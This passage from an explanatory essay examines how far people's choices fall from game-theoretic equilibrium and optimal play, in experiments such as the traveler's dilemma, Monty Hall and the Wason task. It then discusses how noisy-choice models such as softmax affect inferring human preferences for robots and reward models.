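where *R* is the penalty and 121 is the number of possible claims. It pays to go on raising the claim until it reaches 300 − 2*R*. With a penalty of 5 this is 290, and with a penalty of 180 even the first step up from 180 is a mistake. Each further level of reasoning lowers the claim by about one cent in the low-penalty game, so a player would need more than a hundred levels to arrive at the equilibrium.

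The students' average claim was closer to the equilibrium of 180 than to the random average of 240 when the penalty was high, but not when it was low. With the high penalty, they claimed 201 on average, which is 21 from the equilibrium and 39 from the random average. With the low penalty, they claimed 280 on average, which is 100 from the equilibrium and 40 from the random average.

The same students look much better if we ask what they could have earned against each other. The published averages allow a rough calculation. With the low penalty, if 80% claimed 300, the others must have claimed about 200 on average. With the high penalty, if 80% claimed 180, the others claimed about 285. Treating everyone in the smaller group as making the same claim gives these results:

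| | Penalty of 180 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best claim against these players | 180 | 299 |
| Payoff from the best claim | 216 | 282 |
| Students' average payoff | 184 | 264 |
| Payoff from a random claim | 76 | 235 |
| Payoff from the equilibrium claim | 216 | 185 |
| Share of payoff gap closed by the students | 77% | 61% |

In both versions, the students closed more than half of the gap between random claims and the best response. With the low penalty, following the equilibrium would have been a costly mistake, earning less than claiming at random. Claiming 300 is never strictly the best choice, but it earned 279 cents, only 3 less than the best claim.

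Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* makes the same point about a version with claims from 2 to 100. The equilibrium claim of 2 is the best response only if the other player claims 2 or 3.

Training in game theory doesn't lead people to the equilibrium either. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, asked members of the Game Theory Society for a strategy and for their belief about the average strategy of the others. Very few expected and played the equilibrium, and a fifth made the highest claim. The equilibrium claim would have earned the least against the strategies submitted, so the experts who avoided it were right.

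### A game where equilibrium and random play coincide

Goeree and Holt also had 50 students play matching pennies once, with a prize for Row that made the game lopsided:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top 50% of the time and Column plays Left 12.5% of the time, but 96% of the Row players chose Top and 16% of the Column players chose Left. When the prize was 44 instead of 320, the equilibrium rates were 50% for Top and 91% for Left, but only 8% of Row players chose Top and 80% of Column players chose Left.

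In equilibrium, Row players choose Top and Bottom equally often, just as they would if they chose at random, so their behaviour can't be closer to equilibrium than to random choice. Their actual choices were far from an even split, and rightly so, because given what Column players did, Top was the better option when the prize was 320 and Bottom was better when it was 44. Row players went 92% of the way from random choice to the best response with the prize of 320, and 84% with the prize of 44. Column players went 68% and 60% of the way.

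With equal prizes of 80, by contrast, 48% of Row players chose Top and 48% of Column players chose Left, almost exactly as in equilibrium. Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium analysis seems to work "only by coincidence", when the payoffs are symmetric. Testing only the symmetric game would therefore have made the equilibrium analysis look successful.

A taste for fairness predicts the opposite of what happened in the lopsided game. If Column players dislike earning much less than Row, Row has to play Bottom more than half the time to keep them indifferent, but hardly anyone did.

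Goeree and Holt chose all ten of their games in this way, with one set of payoffs for which equilibrium predicts behaviour well and another for which it fails. Their results show that payoff changes that don't affect the equilibrium can move people from one end of the range to the other. The results can't show how common such failures are. The random sample of Zhu and colleagues is better evidence for that.

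### What practice changes

Defenders of equilibrium often reply that it describes what people learn to do, and not what they do at first. In an earlier experiment by Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and Holt summarise, people played the traveler's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners. Claims ranged from 80 to 200, so the equilibrium was 80 and a random claim averaged 140:

| Penalty | Average claim in the last three rounds | Distance from equilibrium | Distance from the random average |
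|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 115 | 55 |
| 10 | 186 | 106 | 46 |
| 20 | 119 | 39 | 21 |
| 25 | 138 | 58 | 2 |
| 50 | 85 | 5 | 55 |
| 80 | 81 | 1 | 59 |

After practice, people were closer to equilibrium only with the two highest penalties. With a penalty of 5, they moved away from it, as the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. One would expect this if people learn from their earnings, because when most others claim close to 200, a player who tries a low claim earns less and has no reason to repeat it.

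The average claim of 138 for a penalty of 25 is almost exactly what random claims would average, but it could come from some people claiming high and others claiming low. Goeree and Holt report that the distribution of claims in the final five rounds was close to that of a softmax equilibrium.

In Ochs's version of lopsided matching pennies, Column players moved closer to equilibrium with practice. Their choices were closer to a 50–50 split than to equilibrium in the first two blocks of 16 rounds, but closer to equilibrium in the third.

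How close people come to equilibrium can also differ between the two sides of a game, which a single statement about both sides would hide. In the first game of Selten and Chmura's experiment, Row players were one percentage point from equilibrium and 42 from random play, while Column players were 22 points from equilibrium and 19 from random play.

Experience doesn't reliably lead people to equilibrium. It seems to improve their responses to their actual opponents, which brings them closer to equilibrium only if the equilibrium action pays well while others are still making mistakes. In the traveler's dilemma with a low penalty, the equilibrium action doesn't pay well against such opponents.

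### Players whom noisy best response does not describe

So far, a noisy best response to somewhat mistaken beliefs has accounted for people's choices fairly well. Wolff (2025), in *Heuristic centred-belief players*, found a simple game in which it doesn't. Each of two players names a prize of 27, 30 or 33 and receives it if the other names a different one. If both name the same prize, they get nothing.

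The following table compares the choices of 168 people with the symmetric equilibrium, and gives the average payoff of each prize against these people:

| Prize | Equilibrium | People | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 26% | 31% | 18.6 |
| 30 | 34% | 21% | 23.7 |
| 33 | 40% | 48% | 17.2 |

People's choices were closer to equilibrium than to random choice (squared distances of 0.026 and 0.037). But they chose the most profitable prize least often and the least profitable one most often. They earned 19.0 on average, less than the 19.8 they would have earned by choosing at random. No monotone choice rule with correct beliefs can produce this pattern at any level of precision.

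Wolff found similar results across 18 variants with different prizes, numbers of options, methods of payment and groups of people. In all 18, people chose the second-highest prize less often than in equilibrium. In 13, they also chose the highest prize most often and the second-highest less often than the third-highest. According to a 2023 version of the paper, Wolff asked 80 experimental economists to predict the result. Only 16 expected a dip in the middle, while 32 expected a peak there.

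Wolff then asked players what they thought their opponents would do. Of those who chose the highest prize, 81% were playing a best response to their stated belief, compared with a third of those who chose one of the other two. When players departed from their best response, they took the second-best option 83% of the time. Most players therefore responded sensibly to their beliefs, but the beliefs themselves were the bigger problem, since only about 10% stated one that made the truly best prize look best.

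About half the players fitted *noisy introspection*, a model by Goeree and Holt that combines softmax with level-k reasoning. In this model, each step of reasoning is noisier than the last, because thinking about what others think is harder than comparing one's own payoffs. Goeree and Holt estimated from 37 simple games that the noise grows about fourfold with each step. Unlike in quantal response equilibrium, players can be wrong about how others will play.

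Another quarter of the players thought that the opponent would most likely choose the middle option and that the options on either side were about equally likely. Wolff calls them *heuristic centred-belief players*. They rarely chose the middle prize themselves, and without them the dip in the middle disappears. Wolff argues that softmax doesn't readily explain how they got from their beliefs to their choices either.

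The group's average choices alone do not establish this second claim. In a version with prizes of 17, 20 and 23, these players chose them 28%, 12% and 60% of the time. Suppose they all gave the middle prize a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Softmax with a precision of 0.2 would then predict 25%, 14% and 61%, which is very close. So the case against softmax has to come from comparing individual players' choices with the beliefs they stated. The evidence that their beliefs are unusual is stronger.

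These players also behave differently in the 11–20 game, where a player receives the amount they request, from 11 to 20, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. In existing data on this game, centred-belief players were 8–17% of the population but made 50–67% of all requests below 17. When Wolff had the same people play both games, those whose beliefs in the first game were centred were three times as likely as the others to request less than 17 in the second, which suggests that their beliefs were not only noise.

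Their habit seems to depend on how the game looks. Wolff found no such players in versions of the 11–20 game that listed the amounts in scrambled order, although the payoffs were the same.

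## When people do worse than chance

The people in Wolff's three-prize game would have earned more by choosing at random. When people avoid the best action, a noisy-choice model provably cannot fit their choices at any level of precision.

Suppose a person chooses among *n* actions, and *b* is the best of them. Under a monotone choice rule, nobody takes a worse action more often than a better one, so *P*(*b*) is at least as large as the probability of every action. Adding up these *n* inequalities gives

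$$n\,P(b) \ge \sum_a P(a) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(b) \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

If people take the best action less than 1/*n* of the time, by more than sampling error can explain, their behavior rules out softmax at every precision, a fixed error rate of any size, and every mixture of the two. Letting each person follow a different monotone rule can't explain the result either, because each would still take the best action at least 1/*n* of the time, and so would the group.

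The test depends on how often people choose each action, not on how much they earn. If the available payoffs are 10, 9 and 0, people who always choose the 9 fail the test, even though they close 73% of the gap between the random policy's average payoff and the best possible payoff. With only two actions, however, anyone who fails the test also earns less than the random policy.

### Staying with the first door

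In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it and then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times out of three.

*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on the problem and cites research across several cultures in which 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. If 87% stay, the group wins 38% of the time on average. Choosing by coin toss would win 50% and always switching 67%, so these people close −74% of the payoff gap between the two. Softmax can match them only with a negative precision, and a modeller who interpreted that literally would conclude that they prefer losing.

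People also make this mistake when they play for money. In *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (James, Friedman and colleagues, 2018), 77 Californian students each played 30 rounds at 70 cents per win, with a three-coloured die instead of doors. The 14 who started with the original problem switched in 39% of their first ten rounds. After ten rounds of another version, they returned to the original and switched in 38%. With so few people, these rates are weaker evidence of below-chance choice than the surveys are.

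The wording mattered far more than the money. In one version, the experimenter told the student that switching would win if *either* of the other two colours came up, instead of revealing a losing colour. The chances were the same, yet students switched 92% of the time, compared with 45% across all rounds of the original. Only eight students played this exact version, but in the five other versions with the same kind of offer, students switched 78% to 90% of the time. Students did well from the first ten rounds, so they didn't need to learn from experience.

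Practice with the original problem helps more slowly. Most of the studies Saenen and colleagues reviewed found that people switched more often over repeated rounds, but none found that they ended up switching every time. In one comparison, pigeons learned to switch more reliably than people did. Some people seem to match probabilities, switching in about two thirds of rounds because switching wins about two thirds of the time. This wins 56% of rounds, a third of the way from random to optimal play. A softmax model can fit that rate of switching, even though the person may be looking for a pattern that would win every round.

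Discussion and competition help more. In *Do institutions promote rationality?*, Tyran and Slembeck had people play 40 rounds alone or in groups of three, and paid them either for their own results or for how they did relative to others. Groups that competed switched most. Tyran and Slembeck conclude that communication and competition can eliminate the error entirely. They must mean something less than switching every time, because Saenen and colleagues include this experiment in their review.

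### Choosing the wrong cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with more than two options. In it, a friend has a deck of cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, and claims that every card with an even number is green on the back. Four cards on the table show 3, 8, green and brown. Which cards should you turn over to find out whether he is telling the truth?

The right answer is the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number with a brown back can break the rule. Most people choose the 8, but many add the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on the other side.

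There are 16 possible selections of the four cards, including none and all four, so someone who tossed a coin for each card would be right 6.25% of the time. In early results that Wason and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1970, 4% of people were right. That is below chance, but a gap of about two percentage points could easily be luck unless several hundred people took part.

The full set of answers is much stronger evidence against a monotone rule. In the same results, 46% of people chose the equivalent of the 8 and the green card, and another 33% chose the equivalent of the 8 alone. Under a monotone rule, no wrong selection can be more common than the right one, but here people chose the 8 and the green card more than ten times as often as the right cards. The 1/*n* test can miss such violations because it uses only how often people choose the best action.

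Later samples have often done better than 4%, though *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking* describes a success rate of about 10% or less as typical across times and places. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) used the version with numbers and colours in an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, and 14% of the answers were right. Whether that beats chance depends on which answers a random guesser chooses among. Someone who knows that the answer is two cards, and picks two at random, is right one time in six, or about 17%.

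Enke and colleagues wanted to know whether people would do better if enough money was at stake. Their largest bonus was worth more than a month's income to the typical student. They also used a reworded problem, in which the student has to enforce a minimum drinking age of 18 in a bar, and the cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | No bonus | Bonus of $1.30 | Bonus of $130 |
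|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% |

None of the differences between bonuses is statistically significant, and for the version with numbers and colours, the data rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points from the larger bonus. Across all the tasks in the experiment, students with the larger bonus did try harder, spending 39% longer on each question than those with the small bonus.

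Softmax with a constant precision fails badly here. With the small bonus, the correct answer was 3.5 times as common as the average wrong one. Under the model, multiplying the payoffs by 100 would raise that ratio to 3.5¹⁰⁰, so almost everyone would answer correctly. Enke and colleagues also take their results as evidence against rational inattention as an explanation for such errors, because that theory predicts that people will think harder, and do better, when more is at stake.

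Rewording helped far more than money did, as in the Monty Hall problem. The drinking-age result doesn't show that people have a special talent for catching cheats, although evolutionary psychologists have usually interpreted it that way. *A cheater-detection module?* disputes that interpretation and points out that people generally fail with rules that describe something and succeed with rules about what someone *must* do. These may be different questions, since an even number with a brown back proves the friend wrong, while a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law without making it false.

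### Noise and systematic error

Random slips go in all directions, so they tend to cancel out when many people answer the same question, whereas systematic errors don't. Another of Enke and colleagues' tasks illustrates the difference. One per cent of 40-year-old women have breast cancer. A test detects 80% of the cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

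Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, as do 95 of the healthy women. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8/103, or about 8%. The students mostly gave numbers that were too high, as they would if they ignored how rare the disease is.

Now imagine two panels of five people. The members of one understand the problem but calculate carelessly, and answer 2%, 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%. Their average is exactly right. The members of the other ignore the rarity of the disease and answer 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Their average is 80%, and recruiting a thousand more people like them wouldn't improve it. If *N* people make independent errors around the same average error, the expected squared error of their average answer is

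$$\text{(average error)}^2 + \frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{N}$$

More people reduce only the second term.

Adding people to a majority vote can even make the result worse. The majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, but it is almost certainly wrong if each has a 13% chance, as in the Monty Hall problem.

There is also good evidence that the Monty Hall error comes from a wrong model of the problem. People usually recognise a slip once someone points it out, but Stibel and colleagues note that people go on answering the Monty Hall problem incorrectly even after someone explains the solution. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct solution, about 10,000 readers wrote to tell her she was wrong, according to *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* (2018). *What's So Hard about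 the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) recounts that the mathematician Paul Erdős didn't accept the solution until he saw an empirical demonstration.

The wrong model is that two closed doors must have equal chances. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* traces the error to the belief that opening a door starts a new game, so the host's reason for choosing that door no longer matters. People make the same mistake in other puzzles. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* discusses one in which a jailer will free one of three prisoners and execute the others. One prisoner gets the jailer to name another man who will die, and concludes that his own chance of being freed has risen from a third to a half. It is still a third, because the jailer could have named another man whether or not this prisoner was going to be freed.

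Experience corrects this belief less than one might expect, partly because people misremember what happened. Petrocelli and Harris, whose work Saenen and colleagues summarise, found that people who had played many rounds overestimated how often they had switched and lost. They were also more likely to think "if only I had stayed" after such a loss than to regret staying.

Mistakes on Wason's task have a pattern too. If people decided about each card separately, how often they chose each card would predict how often they chose each combination. *The Wason Selection Task*, an analysis of hundreds of experiments, compared each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones in which each card was chosen just as often, but independently of the others. People's selections were reliably less varied than the simulated ones, as one would expect if people shared a few ways of understanding the rule. In the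 model from *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007), some selections come from reasoning about the rule as a whole and others from separate impressions of each card.

Low ability alone does not explain performance on either task, or in the chess positions where stronger players err more often. The Nairobi students were also confident in the Wason tasks, averaging 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7.

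### Whether people choose well given their beliefs

A defender of near-optimality can reply that people choose well given what they believe and want. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) argues that the show's contestants were right to stay with their first door, given that they thought switching gave no advantage and would have felt worse about losing the car by switching than by staying.

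A small calculation shows how much of the work each part does. Let *q* be the probability that a contestant gives to winning by switching, and let *r* be the extra pain of switching and losing, measured in cars. Staying is then worth 1 − *q* and switching is worth *q* − *r*(1 − *q*), so it is better to stay if

$$r > \frac{2q-1}{1-q}$$

With the correct belief, *q* = 2/3, staying makes sense only if the regret is worse than losing a car. With *q* = 1/2, any regret is enough. The defence therefore depends mostly on what people believe, which researchers can check by asking. Saenen and colleagues report that when Baratgin and Politzer asked people for the probability of winning by staying, by far the most common answer was one half.

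The results with the reworded offer also support this account. Offering two colours instead of one makes the true odds obvious, but the student still has to abandon a first choice, so any regret should remain. Since 92% switched, the regret can't have been very large. A default policy that favours staying is also hard to reconcile with this result, because the rewording changed neither the habit nor the payoffs.

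The evidence that regret breaks the tie is mixed. Stibel and colleagues found that people switched more when a computer had picked their first door, and in another experiment people switched less when told to rely on their feelings. But James and colleagues did not find that a random first pick made people switch more. With the original offer, students switched 38% of the time when a die had picked their first colour and 45% when they had picked it themselves.

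People might also doubt the host. If he offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car, accepting always loses. Suppose a contestant thinks the host is this mean with probability *m* and otherwise follows the standard rules. Once the host makes the offer, the probability that the first door hides the car is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + (1-m)\,2/3} = \frac{1}{3-2m}$$

At *m* = 1/2 this is one half, and a more suspicious contestant should stay. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* calls the puzzle a trick question unless it includes the assumption about the host. So a reader of an ambiguous version may give the "wrong" answer for a good reason. Ambiguity can't explain much of why students stayed in James and colleagues' experiment, where the experimenter always made the offer and the students saw the result of every roll.

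In *Optimal data selection*, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that people doing the Wason task treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world and look for the most informative evidence, and that by this standard the most common selections are rational.

Suppose you suspect that everyone who eats at a certain stall falls ill. You think this is as likely to be true as that the stall has nothing to do with the illness. You can ask an ill person where they ate, or ask a healthy person. This table gives the expected reduction in your uncertainty, in bits, from checking each kind of person, for two towns:

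| Person you check | 10% eat there, 20% are ill | 50% eat there, 60% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ate at the stall | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Ill | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Ate elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.12 |

In the first town, the ranking matches people's choices in Wason's task, where they prefer the green card (the ill person) to the brown one (the healthy person). Most healthy people there didn't eat at the stall, so you learn very little by asking one of them.

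This version of the defence predicts that people should turn to the healthy person in the second town, where eating at the stall and falling ill are both common, and an experimenter can test that. It also suggests why bonuses didn't help in Nairobi. The instructions asked for cards that "can be helpful" in judging the friend's honesty, and an even number behind the green card would be some evidence in his favour, so people may have been answering a different question from the one intended, which more money wouldn't fix. But misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wason explicitly warned some people, with examples, against reading the rule backwards, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that very few of them then answered correctly.

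The defence becomes empty when the modeller infers the beliefs or goals from the same choices they are meant to explain. On this reasoning, whether contestants stay or switch, they must have thought that option better, so no choice can count as a mistake. The theory then fits any behaviour, as it did when Haile and colleagues let the errors be chosen freely. A contestant who stays might think the odds are 50–50 and expect a little regret if they switch and lose, know the correct odds and expect enormous regret, or suspect the host. Telling these explanations apart requires separate evidence, such as stated beliefs or choices under a different offer.

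Even when measured beliefs support the defence, it preserves only part of the original claim. Contestants who respond sensibly to a false belief still win less often than they would by tossing a coin, and a modeller must know the false belief in advance to predict what they will do.

### Whether the puzzles are representative

Psychologists who study *ecological rationality* judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the situations people usually face. By that standard, a rule of thumb can be good even if it fails on a puzzle.

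The 50–50 rule is often correct. Suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat. The first door then has a probability of

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 2/3 \times 1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

and switching gains nothing. When chance eliminates a possibility, people can usually share its probability among those that remain in just this way. They go wrong in the puzzle because the host's knowledge restricts which door he opens.

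People may also have learned to distrust offers from someone who knows more than they do, such as a used-car dealer. James and colleagues tested this by varying whether the experimenter knew the winning colour before offering the switch. Students switched more often when the experimenter knew (87% against 78%), the opposite of what we would expect if they distrusted the offer. But the researchers could make this comparison only with the reworded offer, because an experimenter who doesn't know the winning colour can't reliably reveal a losing one. The reworded offer gives people little reason to be suspicious, so distrust may still matter in the original problem.

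The reply is right about how researchers choose their puzzles. The Monty Hall problem is famous because people get it wrong, so its failure rate doesn't show how often people fail in general, just as Goeree and Holt's hand-picked games couldn't show how often equilibrium fails. Estimating people's general failure rate would require a representative sample of everyday decisions with known best answers, which is much harder to assemble than a random sample of small games.

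However, a modeller usually wants to predict behaviour in one particular task, and the same kinds of error occur outside puzzles. James and colleagues connect the Monty Hall error to problems in medical decision-making. They add that if the error is part of a more general failure to think through hypothetical cases, it may be related to the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction pays too much because they didn't consider what winning implies about the other bidders' estimates. Doctors and patients also have to interpret positive test results, as in the cancer problem. Only 11% of the Nairobi students' answers to that problem and a similar one about a car accident came within five percentage points of the correct probability. Stating the same facts as numbers of people, with a diagram, raised this to 26%.

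## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Psychologists who set the Monty Hall problem can assume that people want the car. But someone designing a navigation app doesn't know whether a driver wants to save time or see the coast, and has to infer it from the roads she takes. Computer scientists call inferring people's payoffs from their actions *inverse reinforcement learning*. The usual method is to take a model of noisy choice, most often softmax, and work out which payoffs would make the observed actions likely.

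### Bayes' rule and the assumed precision

Call a complete set of payoffs a *goal*. A choice model gives the probability of each choice for someone with a given goal, and Bayes' rule turns these into a probability for each goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times \prod_i P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{goal})$$

Here *P*(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the choices.

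Suppose the driver is equally likely to want speed or scenery. The motorway is worth one unit more to her than the coast road if she wants speed, and one unit less if she wants scenery. If she chooses by softmax with precision β, each motorway trip multiplies the odds that she wants speed by e^β, and each coastal trip divides them by e^β. After seven motorway trips and three coastal trips, the odds are e^(4β) to 1.

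| Assumed precision | Odds that she wants speed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 485 million to 1 | almost certain |

The ten trips are the same in every row, so all the extra confidence comes from the assumption about how careful she is. A modeller who assumes she is more careful than she really is will be far too sure of the answer.

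In this case the modeller could have noticed that a precision of 5 didn't fit her choices. At that precision, she would take the road she likes less about once in 150 trips, whichever goal she has, so three or more such trips out of ten would be extremely unlikely. A modeller who treats precisions of 0.2, 1 and 5 as equally likely at the start, and applies Bayes' rule to precision and goal together, ends up almost ruling out 5 and giving an 84% probability that her goal is speed. This check works only because the example fixes the payoff difference at one unit, which lets the modeller separate precision from payoff.

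Assuming a low precision doesn't protect the modeller against systematic error. Suppose the driver prefers the coast but usually takes the motorway out of habit. After she takes the motorway on 70 trips out of 100, the modeller's odds that she wants speed are almost 3,000 to 1, even at a precision of 0.2. The softmax model counts each habitual trip as new evidence of her preference, so the modeller becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the trips accumulate.

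### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People reveal what they want in many ways besides doing a task themselves. Jeon and colleagues showed that one can interpret many of them as softmax choices, once the modeller has specified the options the person was choosing among and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it:

| What the person does | Options she chose among | What her choice stands for |
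|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes she is shown | The two routes | The route itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route she could have taken | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot aside | Every push she could have given | The planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or letting it continue | The route so far, followed by standing still |

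If we model people as noisily optimal, even switching off a robot tells us something about what a person wants, because it implies that standing still was probably better than what the robot was about to do. Shoes lined up neatly by the door are also evidence, because somebody chose to put them there.

The options a person chooses from determine what the robot can learn from her choice. If two routes both end at the right place and only one crosses the rug, her choice between them shows whether she minds the robot crossing the rug, but not whether she cares where it ends up. A demonstration shows both, because she could have walked a route that ended somewhere else.

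Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller can get the options wrong when those options are only implicit. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes a person could reach the off switch will take her inaction as approval. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong list of options can have catastrophic effects on the inference.

For a comparison between two options *A* and *B* with payoffs *r*, softmax with a precision of 1 becomes

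$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this the *Bradley–Terry model*. Developers use it to train language models on human preferences. They ask people which of two answers to a request is better, and train a separate program, the reward model, to score each answer so that the formula reproduces people's choices. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

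The formula can be tested on sets of three answers. If people prefer *A* to *B* 73% of the time and *B* to *C* 73% of the time, each gap is one point, so *A* and *C* are two points apart and people should prefer *A* to *C* 88% of the time.

A single comparison is harder to interpret. If 60% of people prefer *A*, the gap is 0.4 points. The same gap could arise because the answers are almost equally good, because *A* is much better but many people didn't read carefully, or because 60% firmly prefer *A* and 40% just as firmly prefer *B*. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that well-known work on learning from comparisons leaves precision out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone.

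### What behaviour can't reveal

A person who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a person's goal into behaviour a *planner*. They proved that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is.

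Softmax has the same ambiguity. If we reverse the signs of the precision and every payoff, the product of precision and payoff stays the same, and so does every choice probability. Someone who perfectly pursues a goal therefore makes the same choices as someone who perfectly avoids the opposite goal.

More data can't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together. Three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

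- She wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and fails perfectly.

Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation also gives one of about the same length, so simplicity can't rule that out either.

The sensible explanation, with ordinary wishes and human biases, is probably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove this part. Their results also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. They assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing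 a sign, take little code.

The ambiguity matters to anyone building a machine to help people. Without any assumption about the planner, every goal remains possible, so whatever policy the machine follows will fall short of the best policy under some goal by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The observer therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. One such assumption is that people are noisily optimal. It requires a positive precision, which rules out a person who always chooses what they want least.

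The assumption that people are closer to optimal than to random is consistent with everyone wanting to do exactly what they do, which would make everyone perfectly optimal. We can therefore use it to learn about people's goals only if we also assume something about which goals are plausible, such as that contestants in the Monty Hall problem would rather have a car than a goat.

### Estimating the precision

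Ghosal and colleagues tried to measure precision instead of assuming it. They first gave a person a known goal and fitted the precision to what the person did, then used the fitted value to infer an unknown goal. In simulations on small grids, they used 20 responses to fit the precision and five more to find the right goal among 1,000. When the simulated person was very noisy, inferences using the fitted precision were much better than those using the usual value of 1, and almost as good as those using the true precision.

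They also found that overestimating precision does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, her true goal is among the best-fitting ones at every assumed precision. But if she makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to it under her true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed precision rises. They therefore advise modellers who are unsure of a person's precision to guess low.

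Underestimating a person's precision has a drawback when the robot also chooses what to ask. At high precision, the robot learns more from demonstrations than from comparisons, because the person is choosing from a much larger set. At low precision, it learns more from comparisons, because it can limit them to two options that matter, while a clumsy demonstrator will often do something that reveals nothing about the goal. In one simulation, people had a precision of 10 in comparisons but only 0.1 in demonstrations. Assuming a precision of 1 for both led the robot to ask the wrong questions, which did more harm than misreading the answers.

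Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting the precision improved the inferences from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose whether to ask for a comparison or a demonstration. Fitting made little difference for comparisons, which people mostly got right.

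Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be. The method also assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own. Precision often fails to carry over from one laboratory game to another, so this assumption needs checking in each application.

### Biased planners mistaken for noisy ones

Fitting the precision may not be the right correction if people's errors aren't random. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tests how much this matters by simulating people with particular biases. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic about chance events, some overestimated their control over those events, and some cared only about the best moment of an experience. The paper then infers the payoffs twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with softmax at a precision of 10.

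Softmax did so badly that it could be better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A modeller who assumes softmax concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, since the person would otherwise have gone there.

This is partly because the precision was high. At a precision of zero, behaviour has no effect on the inference, which stays at the prior, so with limited data a low enough precision can't make the inference much worse than the prior. Ghosal and colleagues repeated the exercise with fitted precisions for three biases. Fitting gave better inferences than a precision of 1 for short-sighted people and for those who cared most about the best moment, but not for optimists. The best-fitting precision was about the same for short-sighted people whatever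 their goal, but for optimists it varied between goals, so a value fitted to one goal worked poorly for another. Even when fitting helped, the correct model of the bias often gave far better inferences.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make it easier to infer what people want, if the modeller knows about the bias. In a driving simulation, the driver has one of four goals, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever her goal. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge, unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they leave the road to overtake.

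| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss of the inferred goal |
|---|---|
| Prior, without watching her | 1.386 |
| 7 | 1.383 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.690 |

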